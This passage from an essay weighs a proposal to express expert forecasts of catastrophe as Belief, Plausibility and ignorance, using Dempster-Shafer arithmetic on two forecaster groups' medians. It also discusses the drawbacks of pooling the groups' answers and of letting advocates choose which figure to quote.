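He applies this to the starting medians of FRI's two groups, 0.1% and 25%:

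| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

With these invented numbers, the groups see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. They disagree only about the evidence against it and about how much anyone knows. FRI didn't ask the participants for such figures, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest the groups did differ in Belief. But the example shows that you can't tell what two people disagree about from a 250-fold gap in their probabilities. Lohn's two extra questions would help to find out.

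In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) also separates risk from uncertainty. He discusses models in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. He argues that someone with no idea whether the layers will hold should assign a higher probability to doom than might first seem right, because of how the layers relate to one another. Ignorance therefore doesn't automatically imply a low estimate or any obvious number.

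The difficulty with Lohn's proposal is that somebody still has to combine the experts' answers and act on the result. He describes several ways to combine them, and they can differ more than the two averaging rules do. Take the final medians of 20% and 0.12% as each group's *C*, and treat the groups as independent witnesses. If everything else is ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9988), or about 20%, and its Plausibility is 100%. If everything else is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard method (Dempster's rule) gives

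(0.2 × 0.0012) / [(0.2 × 0.0012) + (0.8 × 0.9988)] = 0.03%

for both Belief and Plausibility, which is lower than either group's estimate. Lohn acknowledges that getting such varied results is an important shortcoming. For experts who have studied the same evidence, he recommends a form of the geometric rule, so the dispute about pooling comes back too.

The conversion to probability is also open to question. Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance (*I*), but one could just as reasonably divide it equally between the two outcomes. The probability would then be about 25% for the skeptics' row in the table and about 50% for the concerned group's.

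Lohn replies that accuracy isn't the main aim, and that these terms communicate risk better than a single number. Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the approach, grants that it offers a rich language for describing evidence. Lohn adds that Rosenberg and colleagues have also said alternatives like this deserve more weight in future work.

The two extra questions are therefore worth asking alongside a probability, but not instead of one. Asking experts to quantify their ignorance gives a source with a stake in the answer another number to distort, and a Brier score can't check that number. It also lets advocates choose which number to quote. Using only the concerned group's row, a campaigner could announce that a catastrophe is 99.85% plausible, and a lobbyist could reply that the evidence supports only 0.05% belief in one.
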